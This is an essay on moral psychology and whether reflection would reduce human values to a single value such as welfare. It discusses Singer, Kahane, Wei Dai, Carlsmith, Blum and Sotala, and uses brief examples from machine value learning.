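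So showing that the rest of morality is an error takes a moral argument as well as a causal explanation. Singer's argument works fairly well for the switch and footbridge cases, because few people think it matters how long a method of killing has existed. It works less well for loyalty, because many people who learned that loyalty evolved to hold groups together would still think it matters whether someone is their friend.

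### Care evolved too

Evolution explains care at least as easily as it explains loyalty. Graham and colleagues trace care to the need to protect children, so concern for strangers may be a by-product of parental feeling. If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty and purity, it seems to discredit care too.

Singer could reply that he is defending an impartial principle rather than parental feeling. He later developed this reply with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Guy Kahane argues that they face a dilemma. If evolution discredits people's special concern for themselves and their families, it also discredits the conviction that suffering is bad. If that conviction can be defended, their argument against special concern fails.

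The principle that everyone's good matters equally doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Someone who accepted it but thought pain was good would try to give everyone a fair share of pain. To get from impartiality to ordinary concern for welfare, one has to add that pain is bad. Evolution can easily explain why people believe that, since animals that didn't mind pain would have left few descendants.

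A utilitarian might say that people know pain is bad from feeling it, regardless of how evolution shaped their moral beliefs. That seems plausible, but a mother might equally say she knows from loving her daughter that she has special reason to look after her. Kahane advises utilitarians to resist evolutionary arguments of this kind.

Cultural explanations have the same problem. Singer suspects that Christianity shaped many people's intuitions about abortion and euthanasia, but it also taught people to care about strangers. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether natural selection produced morality in the way that leading debunkers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce suppose. If culture played a larger role, a selective debunker would have to explain why one part of a culture's teaching is an accident and another isn't.

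When a commenter asked whether Dai would discard sympathy for other conscious humans, Dai replied that, after long enough thought, it became unclear why one would keep it. So a test strict enough to remove boredom may also remove the psychological core.

### Judging wrongs and ranking futures

If Singer is right that only concern for welfare would survive reflection, people would then have a simple value, but it wouldn't be the core that dyadic morality describes. Pushing a man off a footbridge fits its template of agent and victim much better than throwing a switch does. The five people on the track barely fit it, since nobody means to kill them. Singer is therefore asking people to overrule the kind of reaction the template would produce.

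The template is also a way of judging acts, while people with idealized values would need to rank possible futures. If a government has to choose between a sea wall and a new hospital wing, neither option involves a wrongdoer, so the template offers little help. Even when there is a wrongdoer, recognising that blindness and the loss of a friend are both harms doesn't settle which is worse.

People also could not rank futures by adding up the wrongs in each and preferring the lowest total. If everyone agreed to stop having children, there would be no wrongs after about 120 years, so that future would rank above almost any other. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly argue that a powerful machine that aimed only to minimise human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone.

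A monist could answer that harm means making someone's life go worse, so the concept of harm includes a view of what makes a life good. That's true, but most of the complexity may then be in that view, because well-being may be several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shelly Kagan's point that philosophers also need an account of ill-being to explain what is bad about pain.

Two futures could both be free of cruelty, with people enjoying music, friendship and discovery in the first and staring contentedly at a blank wall in the second. Without a view of what makes a life good, the template gives no reason to prefer the first.

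### Where reflection starts

Several people replied to Dai's suggestion that most apparent values would not survive reflection. One argued that it would be a surprising coincidence if reflection produced simple values, because very few of the values a mind could have are simple. Expecting a brain full of accidental detail to yield them would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Another replied that simplicity isn't always rare, since much of mathematics is simple, so an argument is needed to show that minds are different. Unlike air molecules, people also often look for general principles when they reflect.

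Another commenter argued that the result would depend on where a person started. Someone who began by guarding their values against simplification would end up with different values from someone who began by lowering that guard. Dai agreed that people could diverge, and thought their different starting intuitions, including those about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions, were enough to cause this.

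The result of reflection also depends on whether people keep or drop a value by default. Dai proposed that people create preferences out of their intuitions, so they need a reason to include each value. Most people would probably start with the values they have and look for reasons to drop some. Suppose Mei has 40 values, and careful thought gives her good reasons to keep five, good reasons to drop another five, and nothing decisive about the other 30. After considering the same arguments, she ends up with five values on Dai's approach, but 35 if she drops only those she has reason to drop.

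A strong taste for simplicity would also lead Mei towards a shorter list. One reply to Dai was that this taste might not survive reflection either, because the usual arguments for simple theories apply to facts and not to values. A scientist who fits a complicated curve to noisy data will make bad predictions, but someone who values music and friendship separately makes no comparable mistake. Carlsmith asks why a standard that works in science should apply to ethics if there is no independent truth about value.

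Some values are also self-protecting. A father who loves his children will object to any change in himself that would weaken that love, so he is unlikely to reason his way out of it. Another commenter objected that beliefs can be self-protecting too, and that this is little reason to hold them. That is fair, but a self-protecting conspiracy theory can still conflict with the facts, and it is less clear what a father's love would have to conflict with to count as a mistake.

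People may also use reflection to rank their values rather than discard them. One commenter approved of writing a novel more than of reading funny websites, but did not object to the websites after a good day's writing. If Mei reflects this way, she will keep all 40 values and put them in order. Recording the order takes about 160 bits, so her values may take longer to describe than before.

Even people who became utilitarians would have to choose between total and average welfare, and work out how to count exact copies of a person and what to do if the universe is infinite. They would also have to decide whether a simple machine feels more pleasure by storing a bigger number in its memory. If each of these four questions had ten possible answers, there would be 10,000 versions of utilitarianism, and 14 bits would be enough to pick one. But the answers themselves could be long, especially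 a test for which physical systems feel pleasure.

Dai pointed out that any pleasure maximizer would need such answers, so they don't show that human values are especially complex. But including them makes "maximise pleasure" a much longer theory than it looks.

### What counts as ideal?

Carlsmith raises a more basic problem for the claim that reflection removes error: someone has to decide what counts as an error. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of them would value it.

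This view works well for factual mistakes. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop wanting it to be happy. Correcting factual mistakes might change some moral judgments too. If Shweder's Brahmans came to believe that a dead father's soul can't suffer, dyadic morality predicts that they would object less to the son eating chicken.

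But knowing all the facts may not settle which experiences should shape a person's values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this may consider the book brainwashing, while those who have read it think it showed them the truth. A sceptic who spent ten years in a monastery might come to see sanctity everywhere, and a monk who spent ten years in a philosophy department might stop seeing it. If a person's real values are by definition whatever ideal reflection produces, nobody can use those values to decide whether the monastery or the philosophy department is closer to ideal reflection.

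People could idealize their values using whatever procedure they now prefer, but their preferences about procedures may conflict or be mistaken. They could instead use the procedure their idealized selves would prefer, but that is circular, and almost any procedure might pass this test. For example, a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be glad of the brainwashing.

Singer has a related complaint about reflective equilibrium. He thinks the narrow version gives too much weight to the intuitions people happen to have. He also thinks the wide version, which Dai's suggestion depends on, is close to vacuous, because judgments that can change so much hardly constrain the final theory.

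Deciding what counts as an accident is just as hard. Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) gives the example of punishment. Anger at wrongdoers is useful because punishing them deters others. But people turn this anger into the idea that the world is out of balance until the guilty pay, and some end up wanting wrongdoers to suffer even if it prevents no crimes. One person might reflect on this history and keep only the concern for deterrence. Another might decide that deterrence explains her belief in justice but isn't what she values, and keep the belief. Both could say they had dropped only what was accidental.

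Carlsmith also doubts that people have to accept whatever their idealized selves would want. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants a world of tiny machines computing something the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith might prefer a world of happy puppies, and nothing forces him to defer to the idealized version. He thinks people partly have to create their values by choosing. If he's right, there may be no fixed set of values for reflection to recover.

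He does expect some agreement, since hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to torture cats. If many people's idealized selves agreed in condemning cruelty, that would partly support monism. But people can all condemn cruelty and still value other things.

### From plural psychology to plural ethics

Some philosophers argue in the opposite direction, from a psychology with several parts to an ethics with several values. Michael Gill and Shaun Nichols argued in 2008 that people's moral judgments follow several rules rooted in emotion, and that people ought to judge this way. In *Humean Moral Pluralism*, Gill combines pluralism with David Hume's view that morality comes from human sentiments, and supports this position with recent moral psychology.

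The inference makes most sense on Hume's view. If sentiments are the only source of value, and people have several that don't reduce to one another, it is hard to see what else could unify their values. But people also have sentiments about their sentiments. Someone who cares separately about loyalty and fairness may also badly want to live by a single principle, and on reflection that desire might outweigh their separate concerns.

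Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley argue that moral judgments share no distinctive feature in their content, how they feel, their function or the brain mechanisms behind them. They think researchers should study narrower groups of judgments instead of generalising about morality as a whole. This is good advice for psychologists, because findings about judgments of incest may not apply to judgments of broken promises. But the lack of a shared feature is a weaker reason to think that there are several basic values. People can estimate distance by sight, by sound or by counting their steps, and these processes have little in common even though they all estimate the same quantity. A normative monist could likewise say that different kinds of moral judgment are all ways of estimating goodness.

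A monist can also accept that people experience their values as separate. Gill and Nichols's work confirms that they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The standard that makes an act right need not be the method people should use to decide what to do, as the same entry explains. If people do more good when they treat friendship and honesty as valuable in themselves, a utilitarian should want them to think like pluralists.

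Regret is harder for monists to explain. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) describes a mayor who builds a highway through a forest because it will improve people's lives, and who still regrets losing the forest. If there were only one value and she chose the option with more of it, she would seem to have nothing to regret. Monists reply that if there are several basic values, she has no common measure for comparing the forest with the highway, so her choice can't be rational.

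Blum argues that moderate versions of both views can answer these objections. On one moderate pluralist view, a broader value includes the conflicting values and determines how much each counts in a given situation. For example, a philosophy department might prefer a highly original candidate to an unoriginal one who is slightly better on history, because the original candidate has more philosophical talent overall. People who adopted this view on reflection could compare their values, but a full description of those values might be long, because the weights can change with the situation.

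Someone can hold a pluralist view of the mind and still favour a fairly simple ethics. Greene, for example, thinks moral judgments come from both automatic emotional reactions and conscious reasoning, but he prefers consequentialism.

One mental process could equally produce many values that people continue to endorse. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that people form concepts that group together situations in which they have been rewarded, and then value those situations for their own sake. He compares this to a program from the AI company DeepMind that played 49 Atari games about as well as a professional games tester. The program used the same learning algorithm and settings for every game but had to learn different things for each.

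A woman who learned her values in this way might come to care about her grandmother's recipes, the sound of rain on a tent and keeping her word. If she found out that a single learning process had produced all three values, she would better understand why she held them, but she would have no new reason to give any of them up.
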